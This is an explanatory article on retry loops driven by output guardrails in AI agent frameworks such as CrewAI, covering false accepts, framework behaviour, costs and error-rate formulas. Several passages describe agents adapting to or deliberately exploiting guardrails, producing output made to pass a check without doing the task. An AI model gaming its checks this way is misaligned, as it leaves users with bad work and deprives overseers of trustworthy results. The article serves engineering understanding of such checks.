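# Retry loops driven by output guardrails in AI agent tasks

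## What a guardrail retry loop is

A guardrail retry loop checks an AI agent's output when the agent finishes a task and has the agent try again if the output fails. The agent usually receives a note on what was wrong, and the loop repeats until an output passes or the permitted attempts run out. Developers use these loops because language models, the text-generating systems inside most current agents, produce different outputs from one run to the next and sometimes leave out something the task required.

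CrewAI is a software framework for building AI agents. Its documentation page *Agents* defines an agent as an autonomous unit that performs tasks, makes decisions and uses tools. A task is one specific assignment for an agent, and according to CrewAI's *Tasks* it needs at least a description of the work and a description of the expected result. A guardrail, or check, is a rule, program or model that inspects the agent's finished output and accepts or rejects it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also uses the word for checks on the user's request before the agent starts and on the agent's use of tools along the way. A retry loop at the end of a task involves only the output guardrail.

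### One loop, step by step

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on recent developments in quantum computing to help her decide whether her company should pay for a pilot project. The guardrail requires at least 1,000 words and five credible sources. Both requirements come from an example in the CrewAI documentation, which uses a language model to check them along with tone, scope and unverified claims. To keep the illustration simple, the guardrail here is a short program that counts the words and the links to websites the developer has approved as credible.

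1. The agent searches the web and writes a report of 820 words with four approved sources. This is the first attempt. An attempt is one complete generation of the output, however many searches went into it.
2. The program counts, and rejects the report.
3. The loop returns a rejection message, the text that tells the agent why its output failed: the report has 820 words and needs 1,000, and it cites four approved sources and needs five.
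4. The agent writes a new version. Any attempt after the first is a retry. This one has 1,080 words but still only four approved sources, so the program rejects it too.
5. The agent tries a third time and produces 1,130 words with five approved sources. The program accepts the report and the loop delivers it to the manager.

The attempt cap is the largest number of attempts the loop allows, including the first. Some frameworks have a setting for the number of retries instead. With a cap of two, the loop above would have ended in exhaustion, meaning it would have stopped after step 4 with no accepted output.

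Designers disagree about what should happen when the retries run out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the loop escalate, passing the problem on instead of delivering the last attempt. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's individual steps, such as an instruction to write data, and lets the third proposal through unchecked after rejecting two. This prevents the check from blocking the agent forever, but it leaves the steps that caused the most trouble unchecked.

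The loop runs the model again without repairing it. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, a study of 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, writes that such a component "cannot be corrected, only re-invoked". A retry can differ from the previous attempt because models usually pick their words partly at random, and because the loop has added the rejection message to the input. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, point out that a model with randomness set to zero gives the same reply to the same input, so retrying it with unchanged input is useless.

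A rejection message can be very plain. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile application in which a small language model has to supply words of a set length. If the model supplies a seven-letter word when five letters are required, the application replies with both lengths and tells the model to try a different word.

### Accepted outputs and good outputs

The manager's intent is to get an account of the field that she can trust enough to base a decision on. The guardrail tests only part of that, and three possible reports show how much passing the guardrail can differ from meeting her intent.

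The agent might write an accurate 1,150-word report that cites six approved sources and describes what a pilot project would involve. The guardrail accepts this report, and the manager can use it.

The agent might instead write a 1,240-word report in which a third of the words repeat the introduction. All five links point to respected journals' websites, but two lead to pages that do not exist and a third leads to a paper about a different kind of machine. The guardrail accepts this report too, because it has the required number of words and links. This is a false accept, an output that passes the guardrail but fails the intent.

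Or the agent might write 940 words with seven sources and answer the manager's question exactly. The guardrail rejects it for being 60 words short. This is a false reject, an output that meets the intent but fails the guardrail.

The invented links are realistic. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. If these errors were independent, about one in seven reports with five links would contain at least one invented address at the lower rate, and about half would at the higher rate. The errors probably cluster in some reports, which would make the affected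 share smaller. The ten systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even when a link works, the cited page may not contain the quotation attributed to it. Rao and colleagues treat this as a separate fault, and their figures exclude it.

Verma gives a real example of a false reject. A program required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter. One entity's name was a street address, and a GPT-5.6 model turned it into "888_7th_avenue", which is faithful to the name but breaks the rule because it begins with a digit. Adding a prefix such as "building" would satisfy the rule, but nothing in the task indicated which valid identifier the user would want. A retry can therefore pass only by changing an answer that was already faithful.

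The same thing can happen when the agent is told that the 940-word report is too short. It adds 60 words of filler, the guardrail accepts the result, and the manager receives a slightly worse report than the one the guardrail rejected. If the guardrail rejects several good reports in a row and the loop reaches its retry cap, she receives nothing, even though the agent did what she wanted every time. Reaching the cap therefore doesn't prove that the agent failed.

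### Four kinds of guardrail

How often these errors occur depends a good deal on what sort of check the developer has chosen.

Format checks test the form of the output, such as its length, whether it is valid JSON (a common notation for structured data), or whether an identifier fits a pattern. They take little compute and always give the same result for the same output. They don't test whether the content is true, so the 1,000-word minimum accepts any text that is long enough, even if it is nonsense.

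With a content rule, a program checks the text for particular things, such as a forbidden word or a link to an approved site. Handschuh and colleagues use a program to check whether a quotation appears word for word in the source document. This catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the sentence they accompany. Within its narrow subject, a content rule can work very well. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own citations, the share of dead links fell below 1 percent for all three, in one case from 16 percent. The five-source minimum is a content rule as long as "credible" means "on the approved list".

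The natural guardrail for computer code is an executable test, which runs the code and compares what happens with what should happen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a loop that runs the tests, gives the model the errors and a record of earlier failures, applies the model's fix, and runs the tests again. A model's arguments cannot turn a failed test into a passed one, but a program that handles only the cases somebody thought to test will pass. The book is therefore right that a test runner cannot be persuaded, but goes too far in saying that it cannot be fooled. The manager's report contains little that can be executed, except perhaps a calculation that a script could repeat.

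The last kind of guardrail is the model judge, a language model that reads the output together with written criteria and returns a verdict, often with reasons that become the rejection message. A judge can check things the other kinds can't, such as whether the report covers practical uses or whether a cited paper supports the claim. But judges can be wrong, and several may make the same mistake, in which case adding more judges helps little. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. The wrong answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, so the exact share is weak evidence about current systems.

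Developers often combine mechanical checks with a model judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that runs the mechanical checks first and sends only the outputs that pass to the judge. The judge can never overturn a mechanical rejection. Under this rule, the manager's report would be rejected if it had three sources, regardless of the judge's assessment.

### Procedures that resemble the loop

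Software also retries when a call to a model fails for technical reasons. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, which documents a library of output checks, describes automatic retries after connection errors, timeouts and exceeded rate limits, with increasing pauses of up to 60 seconds between them. These retries don't affect output quality, because the model has not delivered any output to judge. In practice, the two kinds of retry overlap, because the same list of technical errors includes a reply with the wrong structure, which a format check would also catch. Handschuh and colleagues insist on recording a failed call and a rejected reply as different results; combining them would count network failures against the agent.

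A model may also review and revise its own work with no outside check, in which case it can replace a correct answer as easily as it can fix a mistake. Handschuh and colleagues cite research in which self-correction without an outside signal lowered accuracy, and contrast it with a planning problem where messages from a reliable checker raised the share of executable plans from about 12 percent to 82 percent. A guardrail that uses a model as the judge can be close to self-review. In CrewAI, for example, a guardrail written as a plain-language description runs on the agent's own language model, so it may well make the same mistakes as the agent. It still counts as a guardrail because it applies stated criteria and its verdict determines whether the output proceeds.

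Finally, many guardrails only block. In OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation raises an exception that stops execution by default, and the model doesn't try again unless the developer programs a retry. In Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the same check can lead to either blocking or retrying. If a model returns an insult, the developer can have the library ask the model again with the error message, withhold the reply, raise an exception, or log the failure and let the insult through. Each retry is another chance for the check to miss a bad output, whereas a guardrail that only blocks has one such chance per task.

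### How a loop ends in a false accept

A bad output can pass a guardrail in three ways. It may pass by chance, when the agent makes an ordinary mistake that the guardrail misses. The agent may adapt to the guardrail's messages, improving what they mention while the rest of the work stays the same or gets worse. Or the agent may deliberately exploit the guardrail by producing something designed to pass without doing the task. The second way requires no bad intentions. Wahi's system deliberately keeps a record of earlier objections in the conversation, and Wahi concedes that this record is how a loop can "converge on the grader rather than on the task".

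In all three cases the loop reports success. A developer can count the accepted outputs from the logs, but someone has to examine the work to find out how many are good. The question for any such loop is therefore when an increase in accepted outputs means that more of them are good.

In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) simulated a loop in which the judge's acceptance rate far exceeded the share of good outputs. It started from failed video clips, in which the second of two requested events was missing (a woman picks up a mug, for example, but never drinks). A model judge decided whether each clip met the request. It could see the video and also read the agent's log, which recorded that the generation step had succeeded. The agent did not try to deceive the judge and only regenerated the clips it rejected. By the end the judge had accepted every clip, but by human labels only 28 percent were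 good, because the judge had passed 72 percent of the failures before any repair. When the log was removed and the judge saw only the video frames, the share of good clips reached 86 percent with one open-weight model as judge and 92 percent with a larger open-weight model. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 judged clips from the same collection, a log that recorded success made almost no difference to their verdicts.

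## How agent frameworks run the loop

In CrewAI, the loop depends on a function that the developer writes. When the agent finishes its task, CrewAI runs this function on the output. The function returns `(True, result)` to accept the output and pass the result on, or `(False, message)` to reject it and have CrewAI send the message back to the agent. For the manager's first draft, the message would give how many more words and sources it needs.

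The setting `guardrail_max_retries` limits the number of retries. CrewAI sets it to 3 by default, and since the first attempt isn't a retry, the agent gets up to four attempts. In pseudocode:

```
retries = 0
message = none
repeat:
    output = agent does the task, using message if there is one
    accepted, value = guardrail(output)
    if accepted:
        deliver value and stop
    if retries = guardrail_max_retries:
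        raise an exception that contains value
    retries = retries + 1
    message = value
```

CrewAI's tests confirm that a task ends in an exception when its retries run out. One test (Glama, a site that hosts copies of code, has a version) allows two retries and uses a guardrail that rejects everything. The error text gives the number of retries and the guardrail's last message. CrewAI therefore doesn't deliver the last attempt as if it had passed. Unless the developer has written code for this case, the manager gets no report and later tasks don't run.

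Neither CrewAI's documentation nor its tests show the exact text that surrounds the guardrail's error message when it reaches the agent. The closest test, `test_guardrail_error_in_context`, examines only the final exception. In that test, the agent's second attempt is valid JSON, but the guardrail rejects every output, so the task fails with the message "Expected JSON, got string". The loop doesn't check the message against the output, so a task can fail even when the message is wrong.

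The agent may not learn of a requirement until its output fails the guardrail. In the documentation's version of the quantum computing task, the instructions are to research the latest developments and write a "comprehensive research report". The 1,000-word and five-source requirements appear only in the guardrail. In one of the tests, the task is to list books on the First World War, and the guardrail requires Italian authors. The first list contains no Italian authors, and the second passes. Putting the requirement in the task description might have made the second attempt unnecessary.

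### Several guardrails, and guardrails that rewrite

A CrewAI guardrail can change the output as well as judge it, because CrewAI delivers whatever result the function returns alongside `True`. In one test, the guardrail converts the text to capitals, and in another it returns a fixed sentence regardless of what the agent wrote.

When a task has several guardrails, CrewAI runs them in order and gives each one the output of the one before. Suppose a manager wants five sources in a report. The first guardrail checks that the report has five links, and the second deletes dead links. If two of the five links are dead, the report passes the first guardrail but reaches the manager with only three links, even though both guardrails worked as written. Deleting dead links before counting would solve the problem.

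If any guardrail in the list rejects the output, the agent tries again. CrewAI's documentation doesn't specify whether the new output goes through the whole list or only through the guardrail that rejected the old one. A developer should test this, since an agent that adds a fifth source might also cut the report to 950 words. A task can have a single `guardrail` or a list called `guardrails`, but CrewAI ignores the single one if the list exists, so adding a list disables any check left in `guardrail`.

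In CrewAI, a guardrail can be written as a sentence, which the agent's own model judges. CrewAI gives the example "The blog post must be under 200 words and contain no technical jargon". A model can miscount words, so it is better to check the length with a few lines of code, which give the right number every time. CrewAI does this elsewhere on the same page, using a function for the word count and sentences for style.

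A guardrail's name can also be misleading. CrewAI's code includes a `HallucinationGuardrail`, and the documentation for CrewAI's platform describes a version that scores how faithful the output is to its sources. But in the code that the tests cover, the guardrail's description is "HallucinationGuardrail (no-op)", where "no-op" means "no operation". The test output passes even though the developer has set a threshold for the score.

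### When the guardrail itself breaks

Several of CrewAI's example guardrails end with a catch-all error handler, which returns `False` and a message such as "Unexpected error during validation" if anything goes wrong inside the function. The loop handles this result the same way as a bad report, so the agent writes a new report. If the function crashes every time, the task fails after four attempts, even though all four reports may have been good.

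Such crashes are easy to cause. CrewAI passes the guardrail an object whose `raw` field contains the output text. In *Adding guardrail to a task error (crew defined with decorators)*, a thread on CrewAI's forum, users describe writing guardrails that treated the whole object as text. An example in CrewAI's documentation has the same mistake. It passes the object to a JSON parser that accepts only text, and it catches only JSON errors, so the mistake would at least show up as a crash. If the example caught every exception, the agent would appear unable to write valid JSON.

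It is safer for the guardrail to return `False` only when it finds a fault in the output, and to let any other error stop the task. That error is then reported to the developer instead of causing the agent to rewrite its output four times.

Model judges can themselves fail. In *CrewAI Guardrails output issue*, a user reports that the judge approved the output, with `"valid": true` in its reply, but added extra characters after the JSON. CrewAI couldn't parse the reply and raised an error, even though the agent had nothing to correct. In one of CrewAI's tests, the judge crashes and the task ends with an error about validating the output. The test allows no retries, so it doesn't show whether the loop would have retried after the crash.

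CrewAI can also convert a task's output into structured data, but two users reported that the conversion and the guardrail didn't run in the order they expected. *CrewAI, output_pydantic json fencing still appearing even with guardrail* describes a task that allowed ten retries. Usually the guardrail rejected badly formatted JSON and the task ran again, but sometimes the conversion failed and stopped the run before the guardrail could check the output. In *Guardrail Timing issue*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum, the guardrail ran before the conversion and found the field for the converted data empty. A guardrail that parses the raw text itself doesn't need that field, but a failed conversion can still stop the run before the guardrail starts. These are individual reports, and later versions may behave differently.

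### Separate budgets for format and content

With a single retry cap, a missing bracket and a false claim count toward the same limit. If the manager's agent had to deliver its report as JSON, it could use three of its four attempts fixing brackets and have only one left to fix the sources.

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, count the two kinds separately. Their system produces training data for agents that use applications such as food delivery services. When the agent makes a call, a language model invents the reply in place of a real application. A program then tests whether the reply is valid JSON with the right fields. If the call only reads data, a model judge also tests whether the reply is consistent with earlier ones. Calls that change something get only the format check, because their replies are usually short confirmations.

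After a rejection, the loop adds the rejected reply and the reasons to the conversation, and the model tries again. Format and content rejections count against separate retry budgets, and the run ends when either budget runs out.

If the format and content budgets each run out at the third rejection, a model can fail twice on format and twice on content and still get a fifth attempt. A single limit of three rejections would end the run earlier, perhaps just after the model had got the format right. Separate counts also help developers diagnose failures. If the format budget keeps running out, they should check the required structure or the parser before blaming the model's knowledge of the subject.

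The judge in this system has its own retry loop. If its verdict isn't valid JSON, the judge tries again, up to a limit, and the model that wrote the reply doesn't have to change anything. This would have helped the forum user whose judge approved the output in a format that CrewAI couldn't read.

Retries were rare in both of Lee and colleagues' runs of the system, at 3.93 percent of 154,317 replies in the first and 3.59 percent of 68,436 in the second. But a low retry rate per call can still come with a considerable loss of tasks, because a task involves many calls and ends if any one of them never gets a valid reply. The first run had about 15 calls per task, and simulator failures ended 1,201 of 10,509 tasks, or 11 percent. The second had between four and five calls per task, and simulator failures ended about 5 percent of tasks. Some of these failures were timeouts, so exhausted retry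 budgets account for only part of the loss.

### Other ways to handle a rejected output

Running the agent again is only one response to a failed check. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* lists seven ready-made responses, and developers can also write their own. The table applies the seven to a report that cites six approved sources and fails the check because one source has a dead link.

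| Action | What the library does | What the manager gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reask | Sends the error message to the model and asks for a new output | A new report, if one passes |
| Fix | Replaces the failed value with a corrected one that the check supplies | The same report without the dead link |
| Filter | Removes the failed field from structured data and keeps the rest | The report with one entry missing from its source list, if the list is structured data |
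| Refrain | Returns nothing | No report |
| Noop | Logs the failure and returns the output unchanged | The report with the dead link |
| Exception | Raises an error | Whatever the developer's code does next |
| Fix, then reask | Fixes the output and checks it again; asks the model only if it still fails | Usually the same report without the dead link |

For mechanical faults, a fix has a clear advantage over a retry because it needs no second model call and leaves the rest of the report unchanged, whereas a retry may introduce new mistakes. But a fix is only possible if the check can supply a corrected value, and Guardrails AI notes that not every check can. For example, a program can't add 180 useful words to a report that is too short.

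A fix can also satisfy the check without improving the output much. In the library's example, which checks for rude words, the model writes "damn you!", the fix deletes "damn", and the user receives "you!", which passes. The same example contains a bug that affects reasking. The code deletes the rude word before it composes the error message, so the model would read that "you!" contains toxic language. The documentation shows the message with the original text instead.

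Of these actions, only noop and exception work with streaming, in which the user sees the text as the model writes it. This limits chat products, where a retry would mean taking back text the user has already read. For reask, the developer sets the number of retries with `num_reasks`. Guardrails AI recommends reasks and fixes for simple uses and exceptions for complex ones, because exceptions let the developer's code choose a response based on which check failed.

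Instructor, a library that extracts structured data from model replies, focuses on retries. According to Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms*, the library collects the validation errors, adds them to the prompt and calls the model again. One example checks quotations, as Handschuh and colleagues do. If a quotation isn't in the source text, the error message includes the quotation and the requirement that it match the source exactly. Instructor's example sets `max_retries` to 2.

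PraisonAI's loop is close to CrewAI's, but it also lets the developer set a pause between attempts and choose whether the agent receives the reason for the rejection. PraisonAI also raises an exception when the retries run out. Passing on the reason has no effect unless the next attempt uses it, as another PraisonAI example unintentionally shows. The example requires an article of at least 100 words, but the step that writes the article reads the feedback, doesn't use it, and returns the same 61 words every time. According to a comment in the code, a real program would call an agent at that point. As printed, the example would use up its three retries and fail.

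Flowable, which makes software for business processes, leaves the retry to the process designer. When an output guardrail rejects a reply, the agent's step finishes normally with an empty result, and the software sets a flag called `outputRejected`. Flowable's *Adding Guardrails to an Agent* advises the designer to check the flag and then retry, escalate or send a standard message. If the designer forgets to check it, the process carries on with the empty result. OpenAI's output guardrails carry less of this risk because they stop the program by default.

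### Retries after the agent has acted

An output guardrail runs after the agent has finished, so the agent's tools have already run. In CrewAI's tests, a retry runs the whole agent again, with its tools available.

Suppose the manager's agent has to write the report and email it to her. The guardrail rejects the 820-word draft and then the version with four sources, but only after the agent has emailed each one. The agent then emails a third version, which passes. The loop records a success, but the manager has received three emails, two of them containing reports that failed the check.

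Rejected replies in Lee and colleagues' system don't affect later calls, because the simulator adds only accepted replies to its history. An agent working with a real mail server, however, can't take back an email it has already sent.

*fix* (mahasarabesh, 2026), a proposed change to CrewAI's code, would prevent some retries from repeating a tool's action. CrewAI can cache tool results and reuse them when the agent makes the same call again. But it writes the result to the cache after the tool has run, so if a tool sends an email and then crashes, the cache has no record of it and a retry may send the email again. Under the proposal, a developer could mark a tool as idempotent, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once. CrewAI would then put a placeholder in the cache before running the tool. If the agent repeated the call, CrewAI would find the placeholder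 and not run the tool again.

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the cache is in memory, so a restart erases it. A retry after the restart could then send the email a second time. If the tool instead crashes before it sends anything, the placeholder stays and blocks the retry, so the email never goes out.

The most serious gap for guardrail retries is that a cache matches only identical calls. The proposal is for retries after timeouts and unreadable replies, where the agent may well repeat the same call. After a guardrail rejection, the agent is supposed to change the report, so the email's text would differ and CrewAI would send it as a new email.

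According to CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026), version 1.15.3, released in July 2026, made caching of tool results opt-in. By default, an identical call now runs the tool again. This is useful for a web search whose results may have changed, but it can send an email or make a payment twice. The release notes from late June to 9 September 2026 list no idempotency setting.

A simpler solution is to have a callback send the email instead of the agent. In CrewAI, a callback is a function that developers can attach to a task and that runs when the task is complete. The documentation gives emailing the manager as an example. According to the user in the DeepLearning.AI post, callbacks run only after the guardrails have passed, so the agent can write as many drafts as the cap allows and the manager receives one email with the accepted report. This works for any action that can wait until the end. If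 the agent needs the result of an action to continue, such as a booking number, the developer has to guard the tool itself.

A failed attempt can also affect later ones. An agent that saves its draft to a shared folder may find the draft on the next attempt and cite it as a source. PraisonAI keeps rejected drafts out of the agent's memory by updating it only after the guardrail accepts the output. CrewAI agents have a separate retry limit for errors such as timeouts, and the count didn't reset when a new task began. An agent that had trouble with one task could therefore start the next with fewer retries left, a bug that mahasarabesh also set out to fix. Because this limit is separate, an agent may run more times than `guardrail_max_retries` suggests.

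Every additional attempt adds expense and delay. Lee and colleagues, who discarded bad runs instead of repeating them, paid about $0.30 to generate one complete run of an agent and $0.24 to have a model judge it three times. At those prices, a loop that generated and judged four attempts would cost about $2.16, compared with $0.54 for one. The cost can rise faster than the number of attempts if the loop keeps rejected outputs in the conversation, because the model then has to process all of them on each new attempt. The attempts also have to run one after another, since each uses the previous rejection message, so four attempts may take four times as long as one.

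### What the logs keep

CrewAI emits one event when a guardrail check starts and another when it finishes. The events contain the guardrail's description, the number of retries so far, whether the output passed, and the error message if it didn't. The result field is empty if the output was rejected and otherwise contains its full text. For the list of war books, the log therefore includes the reason the first attempt failed, which was that none of the authors was Italian, but not the list itself.

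An auditor can therefore count the rejections and read the reasons, but can't tell from these events whether the reasons were right. If the guardrail rejected a good 940-word report, only the complaint about its length remains. Other parts of CrewAI don't obviously preserve the rejected text. The final output includes the messages from the "last task execution", which suggests that it omits those from earlier attempts. A callback won't help either if it runs only after acceptance. The guardrail function receives the full text every time, so the simplest remedy is to have it save a copy before it returns a verdict.

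Guardrails AI keeps failed checks in a history that the developer can read after the call, whichever action follows. The developer can therefore try out a new check with noop and see how often it would reject something before letting it do so. PraisonAI logs each retry and keeps a count on the task.

A log should also show whether the output failed the check or the guardrail itself failed. CrewAI's platform has a separate event for technical errors in its hallucination check, so a broken check doesn't look like an unfaithful report. A catch-all handler in the developer's own function would hide this difference, because it turns technical errors into ordinary rejections before they reach the log.

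CrewAI has also recorded some failures as successes. Version 1.15.9, released on 29 July 2026, fixed this for failed tools, and version 1.15.18, released on 27 August, fixed it for failed tasks. A team that upgraded over the summer could see its reported failure rate rise even if its agents hadn't changed.

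## How retries change error rates

A blind retry loop discards a rejected output and runs the agent again on the original task, without telling it why the output failed. Three numbers determine the error rate of the outputs the loop delivers: how often the agent's output is correct, how often the guardrail accepts a correct output, and how often it accepts a wrong one. An output is correct if it meets the user's intent. If the loop sends the agent a rejection message, each attempt depends on the one before, so calculations based on these three numbers are only approximate.

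### Equally difficult tasks

In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 report tasks like the manager's, all equally difficult. The agent writes a correct report 60 percent of the time. The guardrail accepts 95 percent of correct reports and 30 percent of wrong ones.

On the first attempt, the agent writes 600 correct reports and 400 wrong ones. The guardrail accepts 570 of the correct ones and 120 of the wrong ones, so the first-attempt acceptance rate is 69 percent. It rejects the other 310, and the agent tries those tasks again. Neither the agent nor the guardrail has changed, so the same percentages apply to the second attempt. The guardrail accepts about 177 correct reports and 37 wrong ones, and 96 tasks go to a third attempt. After the fourth attempt, the loop has delivered about 818 correct reports and 172 wrong ones, and nine tasks have ended in exhaustion.

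For the general case, let *p* be the probability that an output is correct, *t* the probability that the guardrail accepts a correct output, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Attempt number *k* takes place only if the guardrail has rejected the previous *k* − 1 outputs. If *s* is the chance that it accepts any given output, this happens with probability (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1). Adding up over all *N* attempts that the cap allows gives a geometric series, and the series has a short sum:

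```
a = t × p              output is correct and accepted
b = f × (1 − p)        output is wrong and accepted
s = a + b              output is accepted

P(correct output delivered within N attempts) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
P(wrong output delivered within N attempts)   = (b/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
expected number of attempts                   = (1 − (1 − s)^N) / s
```

In the example, *a* is 0.57, *b* is 0.12 and *s* is 0.69. As *N* grows, the share of correct deliveries approaches *a*/*s*, which is 83 percent. This is the accuracy ceiling, which retrying can't exceed with a given agent and guardrail. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves the same formula for a system that generates *N* outputs at once and picks one at random from those that pass. The results match because picking at random from the outputs that pass is equivalent to shuffling the whole batch and taking the first one that passes.

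Raising the cap from one attempt to four increases the final acceptance rate, the share of tasks in which some attempt passes, from 69 to 99 percent. Correct deliveries rise from 57 to 82 percent of tasks, and the wrong-delivery rate, the share of all tasks that end in a false accept, rises from 12 to 17 percent. Both grow in the same proportion, so 83 percent of accepted outputs are correct whether the cap is one attempt or forty. Out of every 100 tasks, the three extra attempts produce an accepted report for 30 that would otherwise have ended without one, and about 25 of those reports are correct and 5 are wrong.

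Those extra false accepts all pass by chance, because the agent makes the same ordinary mistakes at the same rate on every attempt. With a cap of four, the loop averages 1.44 attempts per task, because most tasks finish on the first.

*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the ceiling in odds, which makes it easier to see what would raise it. Before the check, the odds that a report is correct are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Acceptance multiplies these odds by *t*/*f*, about 3.2 here, so the accepted reports include 4.75 correct ones for every wrong one, regardless of the attempt cap. If the guardrail accepted all correct reports instead of 95 percent of them, the ceiling would hardly rise. If it accepted only 10 percent of wrong reports instead of 30 percent, the ceiling would rise to 93 percent. With the old guardrail, an agent that was right 80 percent of the time would also raise the ceiling to about 93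 percent.

The ceiling matters more when tasks feed into one another. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes chains in which every step retries until the check accepts an output. If a share *q* of accepted outputs is wrong, a chain of *n* steps contains at least one wrong output with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With the ceiling at 83 percent, *q* is about 17 percent, and 62 percent of five-step chains contain at least one wrong output even though every step reported success.

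### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 reports are on well-documented subjects, where the agent is right 95 percent of the time, and half are on obscure ones, where it is right 25 percent of the time. The average is still 60 percent, and the first attempt still produces 570 correct deliveries and 120 wrong ones. But of the 310 rejected reports, about 41 are on well-documented subjects and 269 are on obscure ones, so obscure subjects make up 87 percent of the reports that reach the second attempt and almost all of those that reach the fourth.

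The table gives the outcome for each attempt cap, as a percentage of all tasks.

| Attempt cap | Equal tasks: correct | Equal tasks: wrong | Equal tasks: no output | Mixed tasks: correct | Mixed tasks: wrong | Mixed tasks: no output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 12.0 | 31.0 | 57.0 | 12.0 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 74.7 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 67.1 | 18.1 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 80.1 | 16.9 | 3.0 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 7.8 |
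| 4 | 81.8 | 17.2 | 0.9 | 72.7 | 23.1 | 4.2 |

With mixed tasks, the wrong-delivery rate nearly doubles between one attempt and four. Of the outputs the guardrail accepts, 83 percent are correct on the first attempt but only 59 percent on retries. This is because tasks that reach a third or fourth attempt are more likely to be hard, and a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong on hard tasks, not because the guardrail becomes more lenient. A developer who calculated the ceiling from the average accuracy would expect 83 percent, but with this mixture even unlimited attempts give only 75 percent.

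An average solve rate can make retries look much more effective than they are. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, had an average solve rate of 27 percent on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. Calculated from the solve rate measured for each problem, the figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Current models would find many of those problems easy, but there are other tasks they rarely or never solve. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, 26 were not repaired by any of the 175 agent systems whose results the benchmark's maintainers had published.

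Later successes also take more attempts when tasks differ in difficulty. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) isolates this effect by assuming the check is always right. If half the tasks have a 90 percent success rate and half have a 10 percent rate, retrying each failed task once raises the share of completed tasks from 50 to 59 percent. If every task had a 50 percent success rate, the same number of retries would raise it to 75 percent.

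Huang then estimated the cost from recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, which had used GPT-5 to attempt each SWE-bench Verified task four times. Huang arranged the four runs of each task in every possible order, stopped each sequence at the first success, and averaged the results. The completion rate was 59.7 percent after one attempt, 66.1 percent after two, 68.5 percent after three and 70.0 percent after four. Each completed task cost about $0.70 on the first attempt, while each additional completed task cost $3.02 on the second attempt and $10.14 on the fourth. The cost rose because most of the money spent on retries went to tasks that failed again. The agent was no worse on its fourth attempt, and individual runs didn't cost fourteen times as much.

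Late acceptances aren't always less reliable, however. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false-accept rate as a property of the individual task, since some tasks tend to produce exactly the mistakes that a given check misses. Suppose all the reports are equally difficult, but the guardrail accepts 60 percent of wrong reports on half the subjects and none on the other half. The average is again 30 percent. Most outputs pass at once on the subjects where the guardrail is lenient, so the tasks left for retries are mostly those where it is strict. With a cap of four, about 90 percent of the outputs accepted on a retry are then correct, compared with 83 percent on the first attempt. Whether late acceptances are less reliable therefore depends on whether difficulty or the strictness of the check varies more between tasks.

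*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) tested two small models on 72 programming tasks. A program was accepted if it passed a few public checks, and fuller hidden tests later showed whether it was right. For Ornith 1.5 9B, 17 of the 54 programs accepted on the first attempt were wrong, as were 8 of the 15 accepted on a retry. For Gemma 4 E4B, the figures were 9 of 49 and 2 of 13. Programs accepted on a retry seem more likely to be wrong only for Ornith, and the numbers are too small to settle much. The retry figures also combine blind retries with retries in which the model saw its rejected program and the error.

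Retries can't fix a wrong program that the check has accepted, because the loop stops there. In Rykhtik's tests, the check accepted 17 of Ornith's wrong programs on the first attempt, so Ornith could have succeeded on at most 76.4 percent of the tasks, even if every retry had produced a correct program. Gemma's limit was 87.5 percent. One blind retry raised Ornith's success rate from 51.4 to 59.7 percent and Gemma's from 55.6 to 62.5 percent, but neither gain was statistically significant after Rykhtik corrected for multiple comparisons.

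### When another attempt is worth the risk

Whether to allow another attempt depends on how bad a false accept would be. Let *V* be the value of delivering a correct output, *L* the loss from delivering a wrong one, and *C* the cost of running the attempt. *V* and *L* are both relative to delivering nothing. For the tasks that reach attempt number *k*, let *a_k* be the chance that the attempt produces a correct output that passes, and *b_k* the chance that it produces a wrong one that passes. The attempt is worth making if

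```
a_k × V − b_k × L > C
```

If the guardrail never accepts a wrong output, *b_k* is zero and the rule reduces to Huang's, which requires the expected value of the extra completions to cover the cost of the attempt. By that rule, the fourth OpenHands attempt was worth running only if a repaired fault was worth more than $10.14.

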